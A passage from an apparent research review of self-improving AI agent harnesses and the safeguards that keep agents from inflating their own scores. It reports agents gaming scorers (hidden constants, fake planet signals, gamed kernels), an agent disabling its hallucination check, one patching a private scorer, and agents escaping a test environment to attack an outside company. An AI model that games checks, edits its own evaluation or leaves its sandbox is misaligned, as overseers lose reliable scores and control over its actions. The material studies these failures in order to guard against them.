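Without a clean scorer, the corrupted runs reported higher scores than the trusted calculation gave. The audit of released runs lacks this evidence. The zeros in the rows with a clean scorer follow from the design, because the system ignores the agent's script and reports the trusted score. They show that the protection works against this kind of edit, but they do not show whether the agents became less inclined to tamper.

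None of the ordinary agents' training runs opened the test data, as far as the logs show. But the logging covers only files that the training process opens itself, and Atinafu and Cohen note that it can miss a read by a program that this process starts. The attacker's results are a better guide to what needs protection, since they show what an agent could do if it tried.

Atinafu and Cohen also checked for false positives with control runs in which the agent made no edits. Their detectors never reported tampering in these runs. Without protection, the reported and trusted scores disagreed in 7 of 120 runs with one model and 4 of 120 with the other, but the researchers classified these cases as inconclusive because their system also requires evidence of a changed scorer or a forbidden read. Luna's false-positive rate is not directly comparable, because it comes from harmless edits and the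 control runs had none. It remains unclear whether the detectors would flag an agent that merely tidied up the scoring script.

In control runs where the agent changed nothing, using both protections increased the typical running time by only about 2%. The increase was 25% to 31% for ordinary agents, largely because they ran more evaluations, each of which required additional trusted checks.

The audit covers real runs of self-modifying agents but relies on a fallible judge. The benchmark provides the true score, though only for two small models on three tasks. Together, their results suggest using a clean scorer for every decision and an AI auditor to pick out changes for people to read. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox. An auditor remains useful after the scorer is locked because it can catch edits that corrupt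 the agent's own notes.

Agents may also take drastic steps to learn how a scorer works. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conducted for the research nonprofit METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had left their test environment and attacked an outside company, apparently more to understand the scorer than to steal the answers.

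## AIDE² and the Infinity Machine: scores the agent cannot see or change

An agent that sees its score after every attempt can learn to exploit the scorer without editing it. One precaution is to score the work twice. The agent uses a public score to guide its attempts, while a private score, computed on data the agent never sees, decides what the system keeps. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues built the AIDE² system around this split at the company Weco AI (*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, 2026). Ganesan adopted the split a month later and added a gate that checks each change to the harness against a list of rules (*Infinity Machine*, 2026).

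### How AIDE² uses two scores

AIDE² contains an inner agent that does research tasks and an outer agent that rewrites the inner agent's harness. Each task starts from a working program and a number to improve, such as the accuracy of a model the program trains. The inner agent edits the program, runs it, looks at the public score, and repeats until it has spent a fixed sum on model calls and computing. Then it submits one version of its choice.

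The system scores that version on private data. In an image-classification task, for instance, the public score could be the accuracy on one set of pictures and the private score the accuracy on another. The grade of an inner agent a is its average private score:

g(a) = (1 / T) × the sum, over T tasks, of the private score of the program that a hands in

Srikanth and colleagues run every task several times and average the results. The tasks involve training machine-learning models, writing heuristics for optimization puzzles like those in programming contests, or improving other agents' harnesses.

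The outer agent always edits the version with the highest grade so far, and its rewrite replaces that version only if it gets a higher grade. This rule never changes, but the inner agent's rule for choosing which program to submit is part of its harness, and the outer agent rewrote that rule repeatedly. The fixed budget rules out gains from extra spending.

The inner agent never sees the private scores, but the outer agent sees the averages. Before each proposal, the outer agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, so over 99 proposals it can learn which kinds of change raise the grades. The private data therefore serve as a validation set rather than a test set. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) used a stricter procedure for robot control code in *Compile Once, Run Cheap*. The model that wrote the code never received the code's results on the validation scenes, and the researchers drew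 the final test scenes only after freezing the code.

### Seven accepted rewrites

The main run lasted eight days and accepted seven of its 99 rewrites. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites, respectively.

Some of this rise is probably luck from picking the highest-scoring version. Suppose the grade of an unchanged agent varied by about 0.01 from one measurement to the next. The best of 90 equally good versions would score about 0.025 above its true level, which is a third of the reported gain. Luck would add less if many of the rewrites were clearly worse than the version they were meant to replace.

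The rejected rewrites are better evidence that the split matters. Over the three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current version on the public score, so a system that selected on that score would have kept them. Some may have been real improvements, since the private grade is noisy too. Several rejected rewrites fell short by only 0.004 to 0.007, which is small compared with the ordinary variation between runs.

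A rewrite that scores too high by chance does more damage than losing one good rewrite to a low score, because the outer agent then builds its next versions on the wrong base. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single noisy comparison can derail the rest of the search.

The accepted rewrites changed how the inner agent searches and what it reads. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring program and put its entire history into every prompt. The final agent, produced at step 85, chooses among five strategies, such as a conservative improvement or an aggressive rewrite. Every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best program. It also reads a short summary instead of the full history, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times smaller by the end of a run, depending on the benchmark.

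The final harness also has a rule for avoiding programs that scored well by luck. When the researchers replayed this rule on completed runs, it never changed which program the agent chose. They say it is unclear which parts of the harness produce the gains and which are left over from earlier steps.

### Results on benchmarks outside the run

Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used in selection. Three contain new tasks similar to those in the search. In the fourth, WeatherBench 2, the agent improves the core of a physics-based weather model, a task unlike any in the search. The table gives each score with one standard error, and higher scores are better.

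| Benchmark | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 (final) | Weco's own agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALE-Bench (10 contest puzzles) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (22 machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (18 research tasks) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (1 task) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

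The final agent beat the starting agent on all four, by margins well above the standard errors. This is much stronger evidence than the rise in the private grade. The final agent was also far ahead of Weco's own agent on ALE-Bench, but on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench the difference could be chance. The weather result is based on three runs of a single task. Both evolved agents found the same kind of change in every run, while each of the other two agents found a comparable change at most once.

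Part of the gain may come from cheaper prompts, since an agent that spends less per step can take more steps on the same budget. FML-Bench is a useful check because it limits every agent to 100 steps, with no limit on cost, and the final agent still did better there. However, 5 of the starting agent's 54 FML-Bench runs ended early because its prompts had grown too long for the model.

The improvement also carried over to other base models, at least on ALE-Bench. With a larger budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash, the cheap model used in the search, scored 1858 with the final harness, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the starting harness. On MLE-Bench, the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's score.

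In the main run, Weco's agent served as the outer agent, so the improved versions never wrote the edits. Letting improved agents write the edits may have helped in the DGM. Srikanth and colleagues tested whether it would help here by using the agent from step 47 as the outer agent in three new runs and Weco's agent in three others. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the step 47 agent and 0.782 with Weco's, so there is no sign that the improved agent is better at improving agents, though three runs each are too few to rule it out.

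### Fewer gamed kernels and a repaired scorer

Selecting agents by score could have made them more inclined to game scores. Srikanth and colleagues measured this on a kind of task absent from the search, speeding up kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. The agent saw only how fast a kernel ran by itself. The researchers then used the kernel to train a real model, and counted it as gamed if it had appeared faster in isolation but crashed or lost more than half of its speedup during training.

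The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85, compared with 39% for Weco's agent. There were only 38 cases, so the fall from 55% to 32% is nine cases, and the final agent's lead over Weco's is three. The measure also counts kernels that an agent tuned in good faith but that failed elsewhere, which is closer to overfitting. One possible cause of the decline is that the final agent reminds the model, in every request for code, that the result will be judged on a private score and that robust solutions are preferable.

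The run also exposed a gap in the scoring safeguards. The private scoring script for one task had a bug that made it crash on every test case if a program failed just one. The final agent contains a small patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation when it could have exploited it.

The repair was benign, but it means that an edit to the agent could change how the private scorer behaved. A harmful edit might have used the same route. The patch also makes the grades harder to compare. A version with the patch could score higher on this task without doing better research, so some of the rise to 0.778 may have come from the patch. The four outside benchmarks don't have this problem because they didn't include the faulty script. It would be safer for the agent to report the bug and for a person to fix the script, then grade the old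 and new versions again.

### What the Infinity Machine locks

Ganesan, an independent researcher, built the Infinity Machine for problems whose answers a program can check, and applied it in fields such as quantum computing, chip design and astronomy. The system has two main loops. In the discovery loop, agents called proposers each work on a problem for up to an hour and submit a solution. In the self-improvement loop, a meta agent reads the records of recent runs and proposes changes to the proposers' harness. In a separate mode, agents also write the scoring programs, but Ganesan wrote the scoring programs for the runs discussed here.

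Ganesan lets the agent edit whatever it might have a good reason to change and locks anything that would let it change its own score.

| Editable part | Locked part |
| --- | --- |
| Prompts for the proposers and the meta agent | Scoring programs and private data |
| The meta agent's procedure, including its script for finding weaknesses | The gate and its rules |
| Tools and their tests | The archive of earlier versions, which allows a return to any of them |
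| Skills, which are reusable procedures with a test case | Spending limits and the log of rewards |
| A playbook of lessons, each linked to the runs that support it | The procedures that choose a strategy and a model for each run |

Each proposer works in a fresh sandbox that mounts the harness files, the public part of the task, and a folder with an earlier solution to build on and a summary of public scores. The public part contains the problem statement, notes, tools and a local program for checking solutions. The sandbox has no network access, and its system files and any large data sets are read-only. The official scoring programs, the private data, the locked code and all passwords stay outside the sandbox.

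When a proposer finishes, the locked part scores the solution in a separate sandbox. It uses its own record of every tool call to determine what the proposer ran, and ignores the proposer's account. The hallucination check in the DGM lacked this protection.

The discovery loop uses the private score differently from AIDE². It picks the solution with the best public score and then reports that solution's private score, so within a session the private data work as a test set. This helps only if a task has data that can be withheld, such as route-planning problems that the proposers never saw. Many of the mathematical tasks can be checked exactly, and their private score just repeats the same check.

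### The gate, rule by rule

A change to the harness has to pass a gate. The meta agent submits one edit together with a statement of the evidence for it, the cause of the problem, and the failures it should fix. The gate then applies these rules:

1. The edit may change only files in the editable part.
2. Every locked file must be identical to the original, byte for byte. This would also catch a change that reached a locked file indirectly, for example through a script.
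3. The edit may change at most 12 files.
4. The candidate then runs on two groups of tasks, which Ganesan calls held-in and held-out. Neither score may fall by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. The candidate may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run as the current version.
6. If the gain is larger than 0.3, the candidate doesn't take effect until a person has reviewed it.

The first three rules need no test runs, so they eliminate forbidden edits cheaply. Despite their name, the held-out tasks are a validation set.

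The following two candidates and all their numbers are invented. Both change the bug-fixing agent from the first section. One improves its tool for viewing long files, and the other adds advice about particular projects to its prompts.

| Rule | Better file viewer | Project-specific advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted files only | Yes | Yes |
| Locked files identical | Yes | Yes |
| Files changed | 3 | 5 |
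| Held-in score | 0.52 to 0.56 | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Held-out score | 0.50 to 0.49 | 0.50 to 0.45 |
| Cost compared with current version | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Gain above 0.3 | No | No |
| Decision | Accepted | Rejected |

The file viewer passes even though its held-out score fell slightly, because drops of up to 0.03 count as noise. The project-specific advice fails because its held-out score fell by 0.05. Its average over the two groups rose from 0.51 to 0.53, so a gate based only on the average would have accepted an edit that helps on familiar tasks but hurts on others.

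Whether 0.03 is a sensible allowance depends on how much the scores vary. If two versions of the bug-fixing agent are equally good and have an even chance of solving each of 200 tasks, the second would score more than 0.03 below the first about a quarter of the time by chance alone. With two such groups of tasks, the gate would reject nearly half of all harmless edits. More attempts per task would reduce these errors.

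The opposite error is also possible, because the minimum gain in Ganesan's configuration is zero and a candidate can pass without improving anything. Five accepted edits could each lower the held-out score by 0.02, for a total drop of 0.1. Comparing each candidate with the original version as well as the current one would catch this gradual decline.

### Why an unusually large gain goes to a person

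Most edits to a working harness change its score only a little, but an edit that exploits a flaw in the scorer can raise it a lot. Large gains are therefore more likely than small ones to be false. For example, suppose 2% of candidates exploit a flaw and half of these gain more than 0.3, while only one in 200 of the rest gains that much. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 100 large gains would come from exploits and 49 from legitimate edits, so about two-thirds of the large gains would be false.

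One such jump came from the DGM agent that disabled its hallucination check. But a large gain can be partly real, as with the early fix to the answer format in Hyperagents. A person can tell these cases apart by reading the edit, so it makes sense to hold the candidate for review instead of rejecting it.

Small exploits get past this rule. In one of the gaming incidents described below, an invalid solution scored 0.8127 against 0.80 for the best valid one, a difference of just over 0.01. The rule also works only when the current score leaves room for a gain of 0.3. In the only test of the gate that Ganesan reports, the current version already scored 0.927 on the held-in tasks and a perfect 1.000 on the held-out tasks, so no candidate could have gained that much.

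### The only rewritten harness that the gate tested

The system wrote one new version of its harness that went through this test. After 16 runs on three problems, it read the proposers' notes and added four lessons to its playbook:

- Check which approaches earlier notes have already tried.
- Don't count a faster search on a substitute measure as progress unless that measure follows the real score.
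- Try a narrowed search for about a minute before spending the whole budget on it.
- Use the checking program that comes with the task.

The version with these lessons scored 0.944 on the held-in tasks, up from 0.927, and 1.000 on the held-out tasks, the same as before. But it cost $5.50 to run, 2.02 times the earlier $2.72, so the gate rejected it. The lessons had made the agent run more experiments. Ganesan regards the gain as within the noise and leaves open whether such a gain would justify twice the cost.

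The test could hardly have shown whether the lessons were useful. They came from attempts to break records in mathematics and model design, but the gate tested them on five small programming tasks, such as reading a table from a text file and packing items into bins, and ran each task only once. The current version already had a perfect score on the two held-out tasks, so no lesson could have raised it.

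AIDE² would instead have given both versions the same budget and compared what they achieved with it. A cost limit is simpler, but it rejects any edit that exceeds it, even if the edit is worth the extra cost.

The meta agent contributed no edits. It proposed none in an earlier trial and didn't run in the session that tested the playbook. The gate has therefore never accepted anything, and there is no evidence yet on how well it separates good edits from bad ones.

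### Four gamed scorers

The proposers found flaws in the scoring programs four times, usually within a single round. Two of these flaws were in a search for planets using data from TESS, a space telescope that records the brightness of stars. A star dims slightly when a planet passes in front of it.

| Task | How proposers raised the score | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest model that can add 10-digit numbers | Moved four of the model's five parameters into the program as constants, so that the scorer counted only one | Count constants that act as parameters |
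| A code for protecting quantum information | Handed in an unconfirmed larger code that earned more partial credit than the best confirmed one | Give partial credit only to near-solutions with a much smaller error |
| Planet search, first scorer | Reported glitches as planets, with dips of 500% to 1200%, and about 90 easy-to-find double stars | Reject physically impossible dips and add tests for sudden steps and for signals shared with neighbouring stars |
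| Planet search, second scorer | Submitted 240 single dips and 39 pairs of dips, which had no limit on credit | Require at least three dips and limit the credit for the rest |

The lock held in all four cases, but it could not make the scorer correct. The private data also gave limited protection, because the private score can contain the same mistakes as the public score. When Ganesan rescored the first planet catalogue with the repaired program, its public score fell from 94.5 to 30.5 and its private score from 77.5 to 21.75. In the addition task, testing on hidden numbers could not reveal the trick because the model did add correctly.

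Ganesan credits both the private data and deliberate tests of the scorers, but the incidents support the tests more strongly. The final planet scorer accepted 47 of 60 known planet candidates from one data set and 30 of 49 known planets from another, and it rejected all 80 random fake claims. The fake claims are a limited test, since a proposer looking for credit doesn't submit random claims. An earlier version of the scorer could also miss that a dip appeared in only one period of observation. Ganesan found this hole before any proposer was known to have exploited it, and closing it eliminated two of four new planet claims.

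Reading the agents' notes also helped, because in two of the four incidents the proposers had described the exploit themselves. One wrote in its notebook that "extra credit lies in uncapped single events", and another named its hidden constants as a risk when asked what a reviewer might object to. Other proposers reported mistakes in Ganesan's setup. Two found that a local checking program crashed because it still contained placeholders, and they worked around the problem and said so.

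Ganesan also made two mistakes in scoring a chip-design task. No proposer exploited them, but the second misdirected the search. The first scorer had its scale reversed and gave the original design a perfect score, which Ganesan noticed before any proposer ran. The corrected scale reached its maximum too early, so proposers that had already halved the chip's energy use could not raise their scores further, and one submitted the design it had started from. Ganesan extended the scale and started a new session.

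About one improvement in five was partly or wholly doubtful because of flaws in the scorers, even though the evaluator was locked throughout. Ganesan lists 104 runs by proposers on the fourteen problems attempted before the chip task. In 39 of them, the solution beat its parent's public score. Eight of those gains were wholly or partly due to a scorer that Ganesan later fixed. Three of the eight were outright gaming, and five were planet searches under exploitable scorers.

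### Discoveries with an unmodified harness

Ganesan reports that the discovery loop still produced four advances on open problems in quantum information, each confirmed by a program that the proposers had not written. One is a circuit of 44 gates in 6 layers that prepares a state used in quantum error correction. The best published circuits needed 44 gates in 8 layers or 45 gates in 7. But every discovery came from the original harness, because the gate had accepted no edit. The results therefore support using strong models with exact checks, but not the claim that the system improves itself.

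Ganesan made the most useful changes to the harness. Each proposer receives a named strategy from a list, and the original list suited ordinary optimization problems. One problem was to write a quantum state as a sum of as few simple states as possible. The first session found nothing, and two of its six proposers ran no search. Ganesan then wrote a new list for mathematical problems, and the next session lowered the best known number of simple states from 12 to 10. Each list had only one session, so luck may explain some of the difference.

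The strategy list is in the locked part, so the meta agent could not have made this change. Locking the strategies did not help protect the scorer, and it kept the agent from making the edits that seem to have mattered most. Ganesan proposes letting the meta agent suggest strategies through the gate.

All the results come from one operator, one model for the proposers, and one to three sessions per problem. Ganesan did not repeat trials with different random seeds or remove components to see what each contributed. Several problems were chosen because they looked suitable for this kind of search. Ganesan saw no attempt to read private data or escape a sandbox but did not search the transcripts systematically for one. The next planned experiments include a comparison, under matched conditions, of versions that have passed the gate, on kinds of problems not used in the search.

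## Self-Harness and Agentic Harness Engineering: reported gains and a retest on separate tasks

The gate in the Infinity Machine never accepted an edit, so its results can't show how much a gated search improves a harness. Self-Harness has a simpler gate, which accepted edits in all nine of its published experiments, and it reports large gains on "held-out" tasks. Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), published two months earlier, reported a smaller gain, and a later retest of AHE on separate tasks found no average improvement.

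### How Self-Harness writes and accepts an edit

In Self-Harness, the model that solves the tasks also writes the edits, while running under the harness it is editing. It receives the groups of failures, examples of behaviour worth keeping, and summaries of earlier edits, then writes several different proposals in parallel. Each proposal must address a single cause of failure with a small change to a declared part of the harness, such as the instructions or the rules for interrupting a long run. The model also notes what each edit should fix and might break.

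The starting harness has a short prompt and basic tools for files and shell commands. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the harness for MiniMax M2.5 ended with three accepted edits. One added an instruction to create a first version of the required output file as early as possible. Another added an instruction, triggered after 50 tool messages, to stop repeating a failed approach. The third corrected the format for referring to images.

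The gate used by Zhang and colleagues accepts an edit only if it raises the score on at least one of two task sets, the held-in tasks that supply the failures and the held-out tasks, and lowers it on neither. The gate rejects an edit that gains ten passes on one set but loses one on the other. If several edits pass in the same round, the system merges them into the next harness. The merged version doesn't go through the gate, although two edits that help separately can interfere with each other.

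The rule lets many useless edits through. The published Terminal-Bench percentages are consistent with two attempts at each of 43 held-in and 21 held-out tasks, or 86 and 42 attempts. Suppose an edit does nothing and the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on each attempt. Each score then has a slightly better than even chance of staying level or rising, so the edit passes about 28% of the time.

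### Gains on tasks that the gate had used

The Terminal-Bench 2.0 results for the three base models were:

| Base model | Held-in tasks | Held-out tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% to 50.0% | 40.5% to 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% to 36.0% | 23.8% to 38.1% |
| GLM-5 | 47.7% to 57.0% | 42.9% to 57.1% |

The held-out gains are biased upward because the held-out tasks serve as a validation set. The gate discards any edit that measurably lowers the score on either set, which makes it likely that both scores will rise, as they did in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

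MiniMax's rise from 40.5% to 61.9% on the held-out tasks means nine more successes in 42 attempts. Its gain on the held-in tasks was only a third as large, even though the model wrote its edits in response to failures on those tasks. Luck probably explains part of the gap between the two gains.

The gains on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that involve several phone-style apps, are too large to be due to luck. GLM-5 went from 41.1% to 77.8% on 90 held-out tasks. Its final harness had two new rules: read every page of a list before changing anything, and give no answer when the task only asks for an action. The first rule is good practice anywhere, but the second is partly a convention of the benchmark, so it would help on other AppWorld tasks without making the agent better at using apps. On 33 held-out bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the same model gained 1.5 points, which is one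 more successful attempt.

### How AHE records its predictions

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the editing agent change more, including the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, skills, long-term memory, the settings of helper agents, and middleware, which is code that runs between the model's steps and can check or alter what passes through. The run records, scoring program and model settings are read-only, so the agent cannot raise its score by switching to a stronger model or increasing its reasoning time.

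Three agents, all running on GPT-5.4, share the work. One attempts the tasks, another reads the transcripts and writes a report on each task, and the third edits the harness. Each edit is a separate commit, so it is easy to undo.

Every edit also has a manifest entry that lists the evidence, the supposed cause, the fix, the tasks that should start passing, and the tasks that might start failing. After the next round, the system compares the two lists of tasks with the results and reverses edits that didn't work.

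For the bug-fixing agent, an entry might say that a new test runner will fix tasks 12, 40 and 77 and might break task 5. If tasks 12 and 40 pass but 77 still fails, two of the three predicted fixes were right. Lin and colleagues measured this in two ways:

precision = correctly predicted changes / all predicted changes

recall = correctly predicted changes / all changes that occurred

Predictions of fixes had a precision of 33.7% and a recall of 51.4%, against 6.5% and 10.6% for random predictions. The random baseline is probably too weak, which would inflate this fivefold advantage. Only a failing task can be fixed, and if the random predictions drew on all 89 tasks, most were for tasks that already passed. Random guesses among only the roughly 25 failing tasks would have been right about 23% of the time.

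The agent was much worse at predicting which tasks would stop passing. It identified only 11.1% of them, about twice the random rate. A developer who reran only the tasks the agent had listed as at risk would therefore miss most of the new failures.

### The rise from 69.7% to 77.0%

AHE started from a harness with a single shell tool and ran for ten rounds, or about 32 hours, on all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. The best version scored 77.0%, up from 69.7%. Codex, a coding harness built by OpenAI's engineers, scored 71.9%.

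The same 89 tasks were used to generate the transcripts, choose the best version and calculate the reported score, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. With two attempts per task, the gain is 13 more successes in 178 attempts. If an unchanged harness's score had a standard deviation of two points between rounds, its best score in ten rounds would be about three points above its average.

Lin and colleagues also ran the finished harness, without further changes, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which had not guided the search. It used 12% fewer tokens than the starting harness but showed no clear gain in success, solving 75.6% of the tasks compared with 75.2%.

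The harness also raised the Terminal-Bench score by 2.3 to 10.1 points under other models and reasoning settings. These tests show that the edits do not depend on one model, but the tests used the same 89 tasks as the search.

Lin and colleagues tested each evolved component by itself in the starting harness to find out which edits mattered. The harness scored 75.3% with only the memory file, 73.0% with only the tools and 71.9% with only the middleware. With only the new system prompt, it scored 67.4%, below its starting score. Differences of two or three points may be due to chance, though Shah and Kathrotia also had a prompt edit that made results worse. The three separate gains add up to 11.1 points, more than the full harness gained. Lin and colleagues think the components duplicate each other's final checks, which wastes turns on long tasks.

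### The retest on 34 unseen tasks

Wang, Zhu and colleagues reran AHE on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version of the benchmark, this time using separate tasks for search, validation and testing. The agent studied 45 search tasks with their test results, scores on 10 validation tasks determined which version to keep, and the researchers measured the result on 34 test tasks.

| Base model | Initial harness | Evolved harness |
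| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

Each score is the average of two runs. The search lasted five rounds. A ten-round search with Claude Opus 4.6 didn't help either, and its final score was 63.0%.

The researchers halved the original study's number of rounds and gave the agent one attempt per task in each round, where Lin and colleagues had given it two. They also switched off a helper that collects ideas from public coding agents before the first edit, because it could bring in solutions already fitted to the benchmark. The retest therefore measures what AHE learns from its own feedback, though AHE received less feedback than in the original study.

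Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the edits overfitted to the search tasks. Their results support a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that the search found little improvement to begin with. In a separate experiment, they ran AHE's search and scored it on the same 89 tasks, and the average score rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there was hardly any gain that could have disappeared on new tasks.

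The edits looked sensible. The agent added reminders of how many turns remained, shortened long outputs, and kept a run from ending if a required file was missing. But the same group of hard tasks stayed unsolved. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that these tasks exceed the model's reasoning ability and that a shell and a short prompt are enough for most of the others.

### How large a gain the retest could have missed

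With 34 test tasks, a single task is worth 2.9 points. The average over three models and two runs is more precise than that, but still rough:

standard error of the average change ≈ √(2v / (34 × 2 × 3))

where v is the variance of one attempt. It is 0.25 if every task is a coin flip and lower if the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others. For v between 0.1 and 0.25, the standard error is 3 to 5 points. A measured change of zero is then compatible with a true gain of about six points, even at the lower end. The formula also leaves out the luck of which harness the search happened to find and which tasks ended up in the test set.

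The choice of version was even noisier, because it depended on 10 tasks. Suppose one version solves 70% of such tasks and another 60%. If the agent attempts each task once, the better version gets the lower score about a quarter of the time. Some useful harnesses may have lost to worse ones at this stage.

The retest makes a large general improvement from this method unlikely, at least with these three models, but a gain of a few points is still possible. The 7.3-point gain that Lin and colleagues reported is close to the largest gain the retest could have missed.

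### The same budget spent on more attempts

A search for a better harness makes the agent attempt the same tasks many times. Wang, Zhu and colleagues asked how well the agent would do with the same number of attempts but no search. They gave each method five attempts per task on all 89 tasks. Writing edits didn't count towards that limit, which favours the methods that rewrite the harness.

| Method | No tests available: final answer correct | Tests available: solved in at least one of five attempts |
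| --- | --- | --- |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution (AHE) | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness rewritten for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

A single attempt with the initial harness scored about 68% in both settings. Without tests, AHE finished slightly below that. Its only feedback was the model's assessment of its own work, which gave little reliable evidence about what to change.

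With tests available, the best single harness from AHE scored 69.7%. Five separate attempts at each task with the initial harness scored 82.0%, but only because the system ran the task's hidden scoring tests on all five answers while solving it and submitted one that passed.

A developer with a new bug doesn't have those tests, so the agent would have to choose among its five answers by its own judgement, which scored 72.3% in the experiment. An evolved harness needs tests only during the search and can then work on new tasks without them. The 12-point gap therefore doesn't mean that repeated attempts are that much better in everyday use.

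The right-hand column of the table is a fairer comparison, because it counts a task as solved if any of a method's five attempts succeeded. AHE, which used a different harness in each round, solved 79.0% of the tasks, no better than the 82.0% solved by repeating the initial harness.

A search also costs money only once, while making five attempts costs five times as much on every future task. A team with thousands of tasks might prefer a harness that is two points better, if it could confirm the gain on new tasks.

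### Gains on 450 held-out tasks

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Compass*, found a clearer improvement. They randomly chose 50 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for the search and kept the other 450 for the final measurement. They used GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning turned off.

| Harness | Rounds | 50 search tasks | 450 held-out tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting harness | 0 | 54.0% | 51.6% |
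| AHE | 20 | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| HarnessCompass | 5 | 66.0% | 60.4% |

A third of AHE's gain carried over to the held-out tasks, compared with almost three-quarters for HarnessCompass. With one attempt per task, the standard error of a difference on 450 tasks would be at most 3.3 points. HarnessCompass's gain of 8.8 points is well above that, while AHE's 3.1 points could be due to chance.

HarnessCompass follows the same loop as AHE but restricts the edits. No edit may name a particular task, test or function from the projects, and no code may react to words that occur only in certain tasks. Each lesson must include a condition the agent can check on a task it has never seen. Advice goes in the prompt or the memory, and new code must perform an action, such as running a test or installing a missing package. These rules are instructions to the editing model, so their effect depends on how well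 the model follows them.

With this restriction alone, the score on the held-out tasks reached 58.4%. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues then asked the agent, after each failed task, what had been awkward about the harness. The search score rose from 62.0% to 66.0%, but the held-out score fell to 55.8%, so a developer who looked only at the search tasks would have mistaken this for an improvement. In the final version, one candidate changes only code and another changes only written guidance. The system starts from the better one and adds useful edits from the other, which raised the held-out score to 60.4%. If the held-out results influenced this design, the final score is slightly too high.

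The size of the gain also depends on the weak starting point. Lin and colleagues tested a similar one-tool harness on the same benchmark with GPT-5.4's reasoning turned on, and it solved 75.2% of the tasks. Turning on reasoning therefore raised the score more than the whole search did. Some of the evolved checks may do what a reasoning model already does without being told. The finished harness helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 less, raising its score on the held-out tasks from 70.2% to 73.6%, also without extended reasoning.

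All 500 tasks come from the same twelve Python projects, so an edit can improve results on the held-out tasks by fitting features those projects share. Splitting the tasks at random doesn't prevent this. A later study examined the problem directly.

### One harness for five benchmarks

An edit that must work on several kinds of task is less likely to depend on the features of one benchmark. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, evolved a single harness on command-line work, office documents, bank customer service, bug fixing and a simulated personal assistant. Each benchmark had 60 tasks for evolving the harness and 29 to 100 held-out tasks.

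The agent started from a 49-line program and rewrote it five times, with few restrictions beyond a cap on new lines that was lowered each round. A new version had to run without errors but didn't have to score higher than the old one, and Xu always reported the fifth version. Scores therefore didn't determine which version was kept or reported, so the held-out tasks are a true test set.

| Base model | Starting harness | Fifth version | Change (95% interval) |
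| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | 53.75% | 59.01% | +5.26 (1.4 to 9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.69% | 60.64% | +4.95 (1.5 to 8.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.18% | 55.12% | +1.93 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.47% | 37.24% | −9.23 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

Three separate searches with GPT-5.6 Sol ended within a point of each other, so its gain did not come from one lucky search. On 29 held-out tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 66.7% to 84.7% and GLM-5.3 from 50.6% to 63.2%. Xu's results therefore qualify the retest by showing that harness edits can carry over to new tasks on that benchmark. The models, search methods and starting harness differed from those in the retest. Xu's starting harness had no time limits for commands and no protection against very long outputs.

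Much of the improvement came from repairing such basic faults. For GPT-5.6 Sol, almost all of it came from runs that had previously crashed or run out of time. On five benchmarks not used to evolve it, the finished harness averaged 70.9, against 58.5 for the starting harness. Most of that gain came from one search benchmark, where long outputs had crashed the starting harness on 65 tasks and the score rose from 34% to 90%. The average gain on the other four was 1.6 points, which could be chance. For the three models whose scores improved, the evolved harnesses did about as well as the human-engineered Codex or Claude Code.

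GPT-5.6 Luna shows the danger of accepting edits without scoring them. It added code that deleted old messages, including the user's requests, when a conversation grew too long. The agent then kept inspecting its surroundings until time ran out. Luna misdiagnosed the longer runs as pointless repetition and, over the next three rounds, cut the history it kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. A gate that tested edits on even a small validation set would probably have prevented the resulting nine-point loss.

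### Harnesses that adapt to a single game

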